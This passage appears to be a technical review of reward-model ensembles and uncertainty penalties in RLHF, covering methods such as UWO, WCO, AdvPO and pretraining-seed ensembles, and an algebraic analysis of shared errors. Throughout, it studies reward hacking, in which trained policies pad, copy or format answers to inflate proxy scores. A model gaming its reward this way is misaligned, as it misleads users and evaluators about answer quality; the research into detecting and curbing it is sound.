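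There is reason to suspect such a bonus, because the gold model learned from *AlpacaFarm*'s human preferences, which favour longer answers. The smaller reward models would then have learned the same preference from the gold model's labels. Flipping labels at random weakens this preference but doesn't remove it. If the longer answer won 62% of the pairs, as it did with *AlpacaFarm*'s human judges, flipping a quarter of the labels would lower that to 56%, about the same as in WebGPT.

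The design is therefore good at detecting mistakes that the small reward models make and the gold model doesn't. To detect length bias, the experiment would need a gold model without that bias, or a comparison of gold scores among answers of equal length, like the one Singhal and colleagues made with their length buckets.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Five reward models take about five times the memory and computing time of one, which becomes a serious problem when the models are large. Several groups have tried to estimate the uncertainty with less memory and computation.

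In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built their ensemble with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, often less than 1% of the total. Each ensemble member has its own additional weights and shares the rest of the model with the others. Members with so much in common tend to give similar scores, which makes their disagreement a poor guide to uncertainty, so Zhai and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushes the members' additional weights apart. As a penalty, they then subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation of the scores, whereas UWO subtracts a multiple of the variance. They list overly wordy answers among the symptoms of overoptimisation, and they report that the penalty was pivotal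 in reducing overoptimisation, which they measured with a gold reward model, as Coste and colleagues did.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, needed only one reward model. Just before it gives a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, the embedding $e(x,y)$. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Zhang and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of the score as

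$$U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^{\top} M^{-1} e(x,y)}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{training answers}} e\,e^{\top},$$

where $b$ sets the overall size and $\lambda$ (unrelated to the one in UWO) keeps the matrix invertible. The estimate is small when the training data contained many answers with similar embeddings, and large when it contained few. Suppose the embeddings had only two dimensions, with 100 training answers along the first axis and 4 along the second, all of length 1. Leaving out the small $\lambda$ term, a new answer along the first axis has an uncertainty of $b/\sqrt{100} = 0.1b$, and one along the second has $b/\sqrt{4} = 0.5b$. The matrix needs computing only once, so the estimate adds little to the cost of each score.

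They tested it with 13-billion-parameter gold reward models and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. As PPO continued and the reward model's score diverged from the gold score, the estimated uncertainty rose. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models did worse. On Reddit summaries, its disagreement didn't rise steadily with the error, and using five models didn't fix that.

In a second experiment, the reward models learned from human preferences, and GPT-4 judged the finished policies. People decided the cases where GPT-4 called a tie or its verdict depended on the order of the answers. The policy with the last-layer penalty beat ordinary PPO on 50% of 100 summaries and lost on 30%. On 200 dialogue prompts, it won 33.5% and lost 27%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Against a policy with the three-model ensemble penalty, the last-layer policy won 64% and lost 26% on summaries,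 and won 39.5% and lost 31% on dialogue.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by changing how they applied the uncertainty. Penalizing each answer separately means assuming the worst about every answer, even if no single reward function could be that wrong about all of them at once. Their method, AdvPO, is less pessimistic overall because it searches for the one set of plausible score weights that is worst for the policy as a whole, and it measures the policy's reward relative to that of a reference answer. AdvPO beat ordinary PPO by 75% to 18% on summaries and by 31% to 20% on dialogue.

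The AdvPO paper gives no figures for length either, although its judging rules were stricter about length than those in many earlier studies. GPT-4 was told not to let length influence its verdict on dialogue, and people judging summaries were told to prefer the more concise one if it kept all the essential points. Padding alone is therefore unlikely to explain the wins on summaries. AdvPO may even have shortened the summaries, because its reference answers in the gold-model tests were the chosen answers from the dataset, and chosen summaries are short.

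The last-layer estimate may also miss a bias towards length. It measures how unfamiliar an answer is, and its guarantee concerns the distance from the reward that produced the labels. If the raters prefer long answers, the method treats that preference as part of the correct reward. A longer answer would lose reward only if its embedding were unusual, and the embedding of a longer answer made of ordinary sentences might not be.

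### Which estimates to trust

*RewardUQ* compared four ways to estimate uncertainty, using newer reward models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Two were ensembles, one with separate small output networks on a common base and one with separate LoRA weights. The third method switched off parts of a model at random and measured how much the score changed. The fourth was a Bayesian output layer. Its formula is nearly the same as the one Zhang and colleagues used, except that its matrix sums the differences between chosen and rejected embeddings.

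Each method gave every answer a score and a range around it. A prediction counted as confident if the ranges for the two answers in a pair didn't overlap. Methods ranked higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident mistakes. The Bayesian layer came first in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of output networks on one of the three training datasets. The choice of base model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the base model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, which most earlier studies hadn't tried. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, apparently because larger models were more often confident when they were wrong.

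The comparison used a fixed benchmark of answer pairs and didn't train any policies. An estimate that works well on the benchmark could still fail on the answers a policy produces after thousands of steps of training for high rewards.

There is also the question of how large the penalty should be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three combination rules from one formula. They treat an answer's reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$ over its possible values, and imagine an adversary who shifts that distribution towards low rewards but pays a price for each shift. The worst the adversary can do is

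$$\tilde r = \min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

As $\beta$ increases from near zero to very large values, shifting is penalized more heavily and $\tilde r$ rises from the lowest score, as in WCO, to the mean. In between, if the scores follow a bell curve, $\tilde r$ is the mean minus $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ times the variance, which is UWO with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. For the padded answer with scores of 4, 3, 3, 3 and 0, setting $\beta = 1$ gives 1.45, somewhat below UWO's 1.68.

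Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same $\beta$ here as in the KL penalty, so that the developer has one fewer setting to choose. But Coste and colleagues got good results with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a $\lambda$ of 0.5, whereas the formula would set $\lambda$ to 50 for that coefficient. The padded answer would then score −89, although none of the five models scored it below 0. Hahami and colleagues warn that UWO can fall below every member's score when $\beta$ is small, and they allow for separate values of $\beta$. They also suggest that a freely chosen $\lambda$ may be compensating for poorly calibrated reward models. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test the shared $\beta$.

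An uncertainty penalty based on a small ensemble is very noisy for any one answer. With five reward models, the estimate of the variance in their scores has a typical relative error of about 71%, even if the scores are normally distributed. This noise may do little harm when averaged over thousands of answers, but five scores can't reliably show whether the models disagree about a particular answer.

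Some developers average the weights of several reward models into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. As Hahami and colleagues note, this loses the spread of scores needed to calculate an uncertainty penalty. Averaging the weights could make answers shorter only if the combined model rewarded length less than its members did.

### Answer length under a cautious reward

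Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared answer lengths in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. With ordinary PPO and with UWO, answers grew until they approached the maximum length the policy could generate. Answers were shorter with WCO. So subtracting the variance, as UWO does, did not stop the growth in this experiment.

A simple example shows how the two cautious rules can differ this much. Suppose four reward models add 1 point for every 100 tokens and the fifth adds nothing. For an answer of $L$ hundred tokens, the lowest score stays at 0 however long the answer is, so WCO gives the policy no reason to write more. The mean is $0.8L$ and the variance is $0.16L^2$, which makes the UWO reward

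$$0.8L - 0.16\lambda L^2.$$

This reward keeps rising until $L = 2.5/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it peaks at 500 tokens, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ it peaks at 2,500, well beyond the limits of 256 and 512 tokens in the experiments above. The variance penalty eventually outweighs the reward for length, but the policy may reach its token limit first. If the fifth model also added half a point per 100 tokens, the WCO reward would rise with length too, but more slowly.

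The shorter answers under WCO may therefore mean that at least one member of that ensemble gave little reward for length. They could also mean that WCO, the more conservative rule, limited the policy's optimization in general.

Dai and colleagues also tested the assumption behind all these penalties, that reward models become unreliable on unfamiliar answers. They trained a model to predict which tokens could come next in the reward model's training data and sorted the policy's answers by whether they contained a token that this model ruled out. The reward model agreed with the gold model about 76% of the time on answers without such a token and 58% of the time, not much better than chance, on answers with one. Answers with such tokens became more common as training went on. Their method assigns the lowest possible value to any token that the training data doesn't support, which steers the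 policy away from these answers without an ensemble.

This check can also miss padding, because an extra polite sentence at the end of an answer may contain no unusual tokens. An ensemble can penalize that sentence only if some of its members value length less than others do. Members that differ only in their fine-tuning seed share a pretrained model, so Eisenstein and colleagues also tried varying the pretraining seed.

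## Ensembles with different pretraining seeds and the summaries that doubled in length

Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model start with the same knowledge of language, so they may make the same mistakes. In a study published in December 2023 and revised in August 2024, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research tested whether reward models from separate pretraining runs make a better ensemble. The study is the most direct test of how ensembles affect length, because they trained one policy on the ensemble and one on each of its members, and tracked summary length in every run.

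### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to fill in missing pieces of web text, before it sees any preference pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, an older Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The five runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text the model saw. The team then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models per task and size.

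All the ensembles had five members. In a pretrain ensemble, each member comes from a different pretraining run. In a finetune ensemble, the members share a pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seed. Pretrain ensembles take far more compute because they require five pretraining runs. The team released all 15 of its pretrained models.

The experiments used three tasks. In TL;DR, the language model writes a short summary of a Reddit post, and in Helpfulness, it writes an assistant's next reply in a conversation. The reward models for these two tasks learned from human preference pairs. In XSum/NLI, the language model summarizes a news article, and the article must support everything in the summary. The reward models for this task learned from a natural language inference (NLI) dataset, which labels whether one text follows from another.

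The policy was a T5-large model for the two summarisation tasks and a small PaLM 2 model for the conversations. Eisenstein and colleagues tried best-of-n with up to 64 samples on TL;DR and up to 32 on Helpfulness. They also ran PPO roughly to convergence with several KL penalty strengths.

A larger reward model, T5-XXL, scored the results. Unlike the gold model that Coste and colleagues used, it didn't produce the labels. It learned from the same human labels as the smaller reward models, so it could have picked up the same errors. The team therefore also prompted PaLM 2 Large, which hadn't been trained on the preference data, to choose the better of two answers.

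### Putting the members on one scale

The arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores can make the median of an ensemble meaningless. Suppose two reward models give a short summary 1 point and a padded one 0, and a third gives the short one 0 and the padded one 1. The median scores are 1 for the short summary and 0 for the padded one, so the short summary wins. If we add 10 to both of the first model's scores and subtract 10 from both of the second's, every model still ranks the summaries as before, but the medians become 0 and 1, and the padded summary wins. This happens because the median is now always the score of the model with the middle constant, which here is the third.

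Taking the minimum has the same problem, as the previous section showed for worst-case scoring. Taking the mean avoids it because the constants add the same amount to each answer's mean score for a given prompt.

Eisenstein and colleagues removed the ambiguity by adding a term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(r) = L(r) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\Big[\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2\Big],$$

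with $\eta = 0.01$. If the scores for a pair are 3 and 1, the new term costs $16\eta$. Lowering both scores by 2 gives 1 and −1, which leaves the gap and the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but brings the extra cost to zero. Training therefore settles on scores centred on zero. The XSum/NLI reward models didn't need the term, because a label on a single text fixes the level of its score.

Anchoring makes the members' scores comparable but can't correct an error in the gap between two summaries' scores. If every member scores a padded summary 2 points above a short one, then after centring they all give the padded summary 1 and the short one −1.

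### Agreement before and after optimisation

The 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on held-out preference pairs. The XL models averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on Helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A developer going by accuracy alone would have no reason to choose one model over another.

The models differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. In best-of-64 on TL;DR, the summaries that an XL reward model selected scored 2.21 points above an average summary on that model, 1.96 points above on other reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points above on those from different runs. So 11% of the apparent gain disappeared when the second model shared a pretraining run with the first, and 24% when it didn't. With the base models the figures were 6% and 20%, so the gap remained in the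 larger models.

Given the same 64 summaries, two XL models from the same pretraining run picked the same one 43% of the time. Two models from different runs agreed 26% of the time. Random picks would match 1.6% of the time.

PPO increased the disagreement between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at intervals during training and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, and it was lower for pairs from different pretraining runs than for pairs from the same run.

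### What the ensembles gained

The table shows how often the best of 64 TL;DR summaries beat a summary from the SFT model, according to T5-XXL. Both ensembles use the mean score.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Large | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| XL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

The pretrain ensemble did best at every size. Five large models with different pretraining seeds, totaling 3.85 billion parameters, did about as well as one XL model with 3 billion. On Helpfulness, when XL models chose the best of 32 answers, the win rates were 77.9% for a single model, 80.5% for the finetune ensemble and 81.6% for the pretrain ensemble.

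Combining the scores more cautiously added little. With the XL pretrain ensemble on TL;DR, the mean minus one standard deviation won 89.5% of the time, the median 88.9% and the minimum 88.3%, all slightly below the win rate for the mean alone. The cautious rules beat the mean only with the weaker base models, by about a point.

Reward hacking is easier to see with PPO. This table gives the mean T5-XXL score of TL;DR summaries after PPO, again with the ensembles' mean scores.

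| Size | KL coefficient | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| Base | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| Large | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| Large | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| XL | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| XL | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

A T5-XXL score that falls when the KL penalty gets weaker is a sign of overoptimisation. With large reward models it fell for the single model and the finetune ensemble, but it rose for the pretrain ensemble. With base models it fell for all three. With XL models it rose for all three, and at the same KL coefficient the two kinds of ensemble were about level. (The paper compares policies by their KL divergence from the SFT model, and on that basis pretrain ensembles came out ahead.)

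Coste and colleagues eliminated overoptimisation in PPO with an ensemble and a small KL penalty, using labels from a gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels instead, and found that even their best ensembles could still be overoptimised when the members were small.

The PaLM 2 judge was expensive to run, so Eisenstein and colleagues used it only for policies based on XL reward models. In best-of-n, single models did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles significantly beat finetune ensembles on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness. In RLHF, pretrain ensembles won at least as often as the alternatives while staying closer to the SFT model. Win rates fell as policies moved further from the SFT model, but more clearly with PaLM 2 than with T5-XXL. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models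 can overrate a policy. PaLM 2 may also favour long answers, in which case its win rates would still overstate the quality of a policy that pads its answers.

### Five errors that survived the ensemble

The team then looked for ways the trained policies differed sharply from both the SFT model and the preference data. They found five and plotted each during training for a pretrain ensemble and its members.

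| Task | What they measured | In the preference data | After RLHF with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Length in characters | Chosen summaries slightly longer | Doubled |
| TL;DR | Copying from the post | Chosen summaries copy slightly more | Doubled |
| Helpfulness | Answers formatted as lists | About 8% of chosen and of rejected | About 50% |
| XSum/NLI | Length | No preference pairs | Fell |
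| XSum/NLI | Use of numbers | No preference pairs | Fell |

On TL;DR, summaries grew substantially whether the policy trained on the ensemble or on one of its members. Differences in pretraining had improved the T5-XXL scores, but they didn't stop this growth. The summaries might have grown even more without the 128-token limit. Doubling a 36-word reference summary printed in the paper would give 72 words, or perhaps 90 to 100 tokens.

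The T5-XXL evaluator's scores showed no sign of a problem. The plotted run used the mean score of large reward models and a KL coefficient of 0.01. That combination scored 2.04 in the table above, the highest of any TL;DR setting with large reward models. Either the longer summaries were better, or T5-XXL had learned to score long summaries too highly from the same data as the reward models. PaLM 2 evaluations could have helped to settle this, but they covered only policies based on XL reward models.

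The study doesn't show how much of the extra length was padding. A summary twice as long can cover more of the post, and some readers would prefer it. The increase in copying doesn't show how much was padding either, because the team measured copying by the longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with the post, and a longer summary has room for a longer sequence.

The list result fits less well with the paper's explanation that ensembling failed because all the members scored these changes as improvements. Lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble, but for only three of its five members. The mean can favour lists if three members reward them strongly and the other two neither reward nor penalise them. Using the minimum score instead might have limited the rise if the other two members did score lists lower, but the paper doesn't report that test.

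On XSum/NLI, by contrast, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Its reward depended on whether the article supported the summary, and a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer that could be judged unsupported. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model rewarded this simple strategy, which would explain why ensembles of either kind brought only small gains on this task. A length penalty would have made the problem worse, because the shared error already favoured summaries that were too short.

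All these plots come from T5-large reward models combined by their mean. The paper gives no lengths for XL reward models or for the more cautious combination rules, and it has no RLHF results for the minimum, which the team had found inferior overall. The doubling is therefore firm evidence only about this model size and this rule, and another ensemble of T5 models might have kept the summaries short.

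### Unfamiliar answers or shared labels

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to extrapolation. Earlier research had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between two classes, but underestimate it far from the training data. RLHF can shift a policy's answers far from that data, where all the reward models may extend the same trend and give high scores. Their agreement then suggests low uncertainty, even though none of them was trained on comparable answers.

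Subtracting the standard deviation may not help when every reward model in the ensemble favors longer summaries. Suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every 10 extra words. For 10 extra words, the mean bonus is 1 point and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the cautious reward is 0.86. For 50 extra words, the mean bonus is 5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the cautious reward is 4.29. The models disagree more as the summary grows, but the mean bonus grows in proportion, so the policy still gains from every extra word.

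The other possible cause is the labels. All the ensemble members learned from the same preference pairs, and changing the pretraining seed doesn't change which summary the raters chose. In the data behind *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs. Training on a majority like that pushes every member to favor longer answers, even among answers of ordinary length.

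Separating the two causes would require changing only the labels. The closest evidence comes from single reward models. In the original data used by *RRM*, about 60% of the chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones. *RRM* added pairs to balance the data, which left the chosen answers slightly shorter on average. Policies based on the retrained reward model then wrote shorter answers than policies based on the original. Policies also wrote shorter answers when Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack Exchange data by length. If one reward model's length bias comes from the labels, five reward models trained on those labels should share it.

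The lists are harder to explain this way. About 8% of both chosen and rejected answers were lists, so the labels did not favour them overall. The reward models may have learned to favour something that often comes with a list, such as several suggestions in one answer. Raters may also have preferred lists for some prompts and disliked them for others, which an overall percentage would hide. Either way, the policy went far beyond the data, as the extrapolation account predicts. XSum/NLI also fits that account, because its reward models learned from labelled text pairs and then scored a policy's summaries.

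For length, the two causes probably work together. The labels give every member a small bonus for longer summaries, and the data lacks the much longer summaries that would show where the bonus should end. To test this, researchers could ask people to rate summaries of twice the usual length, add those ratings to the data and retrain the five members. If the summaries stopped getting longer, missing examples would have been the main problem. If raters kept choosing the long summaries, the labels would be more to blame, or people might simply want long summaries.

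This last possibility is more serious if length bias is more than a spurious correlation. Fein and colleagues mention this view, which holds that the bias is best understood by separating how desirable an answer is from how much information it contains. If so, some of what the ensemble members share could be a correct preference for fuller summaries. Fein and colleagues also cite a finding that attempts to remove length bias often overcorrect and hurt performance.

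### Later ensembles and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the pretraining-seed comparison on larger reward models and reported what happened to length, and cost is an obvious reason. The ensemble research that *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews has largely looked for cheaper designs, such as the LoRA ensembles described in the previous section. Members of these ensembles share most of a network, so they are more alike than separately pretrained models and don't test whether greater variety would help.

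Dai and colleagues came closest in 2025, although their ensembles varied only the fine-tuning seed. They used four reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter policy that could write up to 512 tokens. Answers approached that limit under the variance penalty but stayed shorter under worst-case scoring. So answers also grew longer when the policy was larger and the scoring rule was meant to penalize disagreement. Like Eisenstein and colleagues, they attribute this to the reward models all overestimating the same unfamiliar answers.

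Worst-case scoring is the only rule that seems to have restrained length, and Eisenstein and colleagues have no RLHF result to compare it with. In a separate test by Dai and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and GPT-4o as the judge, worst-case scoring prevented a decline in answer quality but brought little gain. The worst-case policy beat the starting model 53% of the time after 79 training steps and 52% after 158, while ordinary PPO fell from 51% to 47%. The paper gives no response lengths for this test.

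Response length has also doubled in models other than small T5s. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO in 2026, its average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, went from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When they multiplied the reward by their length-dependent factor, the average after training was 1,178 tokens. The benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, a gain they describe as comparable to or better than that of ordinary GRPO. The extra thousand or so tokens weren't needed, at least on this benchmark. The experiment doesn't show what an ensemble would have done.

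Models from different developers might vary more than models with different seeds. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) studied panels of language models that score other models' answers. One panel had two OpenAI models and two small open models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores correlated with answer length at −0.18, while those of SmolLM2, one of the small open models, correlated at +0.23. The panel's average score correlated at only +0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to +0.06). Averaging did remove the length bias here, because the models' biases had opposite signs.

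The balance depended on which models were in the panel. Apartsin and Aperstein point out that the stronger OpenAI judges penalised length and the small open ones rewarded it, and they attribute the balance to these opposite biases rather than to the variety of developers itself. A panel of only the two stronger judges would have favoured shorter answers. The study also didn't train a policy on the panel's scores. An average correlation near zero can hide a reward for length on some prompts and a penalty on others, and a policy can learn to exploit both.

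Apartsin and Aperstein also tried weighting each judge by how well it agreed with the rest. This worked against judges whose errors were unrelated. After they added six judges that scored at random to a panel of four, the weighted score's correlation with the correct results was still 0.25, while the plain average's had dropped to 0.16. Then they combined five judges that shared a systematic error with four competent ones. The five agreed with each other, received all the weight and reversed the ranking. On TL;DR, the T5 ensemble didn't have even a minority that differed on length, since summaries grew longer with all five members.

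## Why an ensemble cannot see an error its members share

A few lines of algebra show why averaging the members' scores does not remove an error they all share, and why the spread of those scores does not reveal it.

### Shared and private errors

Suppose that reward model $j$, one of $J$ in an ensemble, gives an answer the score

$$r_j = q + c + u_j.$$

Here $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is an error that every member makes, and $u_j$ is an error that only member $j$ makes. For length, $c$ might be a bonus for long answers, which all the members learned from the same labels, and $u_j$ a small extra bonus that one member adds because of its random seed. The errors vary from answer to answer, average zero over the answers to a prompt, and are independent of each other. Afrin and Shihab (2026) use this model to work out which errors an ensemble removes in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward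 Hacking*, a preprint from August.

The mean score is $q + c + \bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average of the private errors. Private errors partly cancel, but the shared error is the same in every score, so the variance of the mean's error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

More members shrink the second term and leave the first one whole.

Disagreement depends only on how each member's score differs from the mean score. This difference is $r_j - \bar r = u_j - \bar u$, because $q$ and $c$ cancel. The expected variance among the scores is $\frac{J-1}{J}\mathrm{Var}(u)$, however large the shared error is. An uncertainty penalty based on this variance therefore penalizes the policy for private errors, which averaging already reduces, but not for the shared error.

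The correlation between two members' errors is $\rho = \mathrm{Var}(c)/(\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(u))$. Averaging $J$ such members reduces the error variance as much as averaging

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

members with unrelated errors would. This is the effective number of members.

| Correlation between errors | 5 members | 50 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | none |
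| 0.2 | 2.78 | 4.63 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

Suppose each reward model's error has a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8. The mean of five models then still has an error of about 0.92, while the five scores typically lie only 0.4 from their mean. Treating that spread as the uncertainty would underestimate the error by more than half. Adding forty-five more models would help only as much as adding about one twentieth of an independent model.

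Survey statisticians have used the formula for $J_{\text{eff}}$ since the 1960s to calculate how much information they lose when respondents resemble each other, and Afrin and Shihab don't claim it as their own. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment in which Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that a reward model ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.

### Five reward models that all favour length

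A length bonus is more regular than a random error because it grows with every extra word. This example uses invented numbers to show how the cautious rules affect it. Five reward models add 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1 points per unit of extra length, which does not improve quality.

For an answer with $L$ extra units, the mean rises by $1.0L$, the minimum by $0.8L$ and the mean minus one standard deviation by about $0.89L$, so longer is always better under these three rules. The variance is $0.012L^2$, and subtracting it gives

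$$L - 0.012L^2,$$

which keeps rising until $L = 1/0.024$, or about 42 units. If a unit is ten words, that is about 420 extra words.

The size of the bonus differs across the five models, but their errors are perfectly correlated because each error is a fixed multiple of the same length. The models' error variances average 1.012 times the variance of length, compared with 1.0 times for the error in their mean score. Averaging the five therefore reduces error variance only as much as averaging 1.01 independent models would.

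The results change if some members deduct half a point per unit. The middle columns of the table give the change in reward per extra unit, and the last column gives the point where the reward peaks when the rule subtracts the variance.

| Bonuses per unit | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation | Peak with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 42 units |
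| −0.5, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.74 | −0.5 | 0.12 | 1.0 unit |
| −0.5, −0.5, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.44 | −0.5 | −0.33 | 0.4 units |

If even one member does not share the bias toward length, taking the minimum score removes any gain from extra length. Taking the mean minus one standard deviation removes it only when at least two members lack the bias. With one such member, the variance penalty stops the growth in length after about one unit. The exact point depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean bonus but quadruples the variance, which halves the length at which the penalized score peaks.

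So the cautious rules remove the incentive to write longer responses only when the members disagree enough about whether length is good at all. If they disagree only about how good it is, the rules usually reduce the bonus, but the policy still gets most of it. The judges in *CoEval* disagreed about whether length is good, but the T5 reward models all favoured it, as far as the summaries show.

### Two accounts of the same scores

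A developer might hope to find the shared error by studying the members' scores more cleverly. Afrin and Shihab prove that this can't work without further assumptions, and the proof is a single substitution. Take any pattern $h$ that averages zero over the answers to a prompt. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from the shared error:

$$(q + h) + (c - h) + u_j = q + c + u_j.$$

Every member gives every answer the same score as before. Now let $h$ be proportional to how much longer an answer is than average. Readers may value the extra length, in which case the reward models are right to reward it, or the extra length may be worthless, in which case they all score longer answers too high. The scores, rankings and disagreement are identical in both cases, so adding a thousand more members with the same error wouldn't show which is true. Telling the two cases apart requires either evidence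 about quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption about what the errors look like.

### What best-of-n does with a shared error

Best-of-n makes the error worse than its average size suggests, because choosing the highest score favours answers with large positive errors. Afrin and Shihab bound the damage. Leaving aside any constant that shifts all the scores for a prompt, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

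$$\sqrt{2v\log n}, \qquad v = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},$$

if the errors follow a bell curve. The reason is that the chosen answer's error can't be larger than the largest of the $n$ errors, and the largest of $n$ draws from a bell curve grows roughly as the square root of $\log n$. That growth rate is a standard result in statistics.

The expected loss of quality relative to the best answer in the sample is at most twice as large. The ensemble picks a worse answer only if that answer's error exceeds the best answer's error by at least the difference in their quality. The loss therefore can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors in the sample.

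With $\rho = 0.8$ and five members, going from 16 samples to 64 raises the bound by 22%. Going from five members to fifty lowers it by only 2%, so adding reward models will not make up for heavier sampling.

These are upper bounds, and the actual loss may be much smaller. They also depend on the strong assumption that very large errors are at least as rare as under a bell curve, which measuring the variance doesn't establish. For a policy that keeps adapting to the scores, the assumption has to hold at every step, given everything the policy has already learned from them. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated policy training can break the assumption by moving the policy towards answers on which the reward models are badly calibrated. The bounds therefore suit best-of-n better than PPO, the method under which the T5 summaries doubled in length.

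### Measuring the shared error from outside

Measuring a shared error requires an outside estimate of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. It could be a human rating, a stronger reward model or an answer key. One can subtract the anchor from each member's score and see what the remainders have in common, but any error in the anchor will also appear in every remainder. If the anchor rates an answer 1 point too low, every member appears to overrate that answer by an extra point, which looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble.

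Their remedy is to calculate each member's error twice, once with each of two anchors, and take the covariance between the two versions. If the anchors' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the members' errors, they drop out of the covariance and the members' own errors remain. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626 as they added noise to the anchor. The two-anchor estimate never went above 0.623.

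The simulation satisfied the independence assumption by design. The assumption is hard to believe for length, because human raters and language-model judges both tend to favour longer answers. If extra length is worthless, but the members add 1.0 point per unit of length and both anchors add 0.6, the estimated error is only 0.4 points per unit, which misses most of the members' shared error. T5-XXL, the evaluator in the study of pretraining seeds, would make a poor anchor because it learned from the same human labels as the ensemble.

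Real anchors also rank the same answers differently. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Mistral, as anchors for answers from a small Qwen model. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to put the answers in opposite orders. An answer key is a better anchor, but only some kinds of question have one.

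They then audited ensembles drawn from five reward models, three built on DeBERTa (an older and smaller language model), one on Gemma and one on Mistral. In the first audit, a separate Llama-based reward model stood in for true quality, and two small language models each wrote 32 answers per prompt. An ensemble of four members from all three families had an effective size of about 1.5. Compared with a single DeBERTa model, it cut the overstatement of the chosen answer's score from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model's answers and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other's. The loss of quality fell by less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Only one single model and one ensemble were compared, so some of the gain may come from the particular models used. Noise in the Llama-based model's scores may also have made the effective size look smaller than it was.

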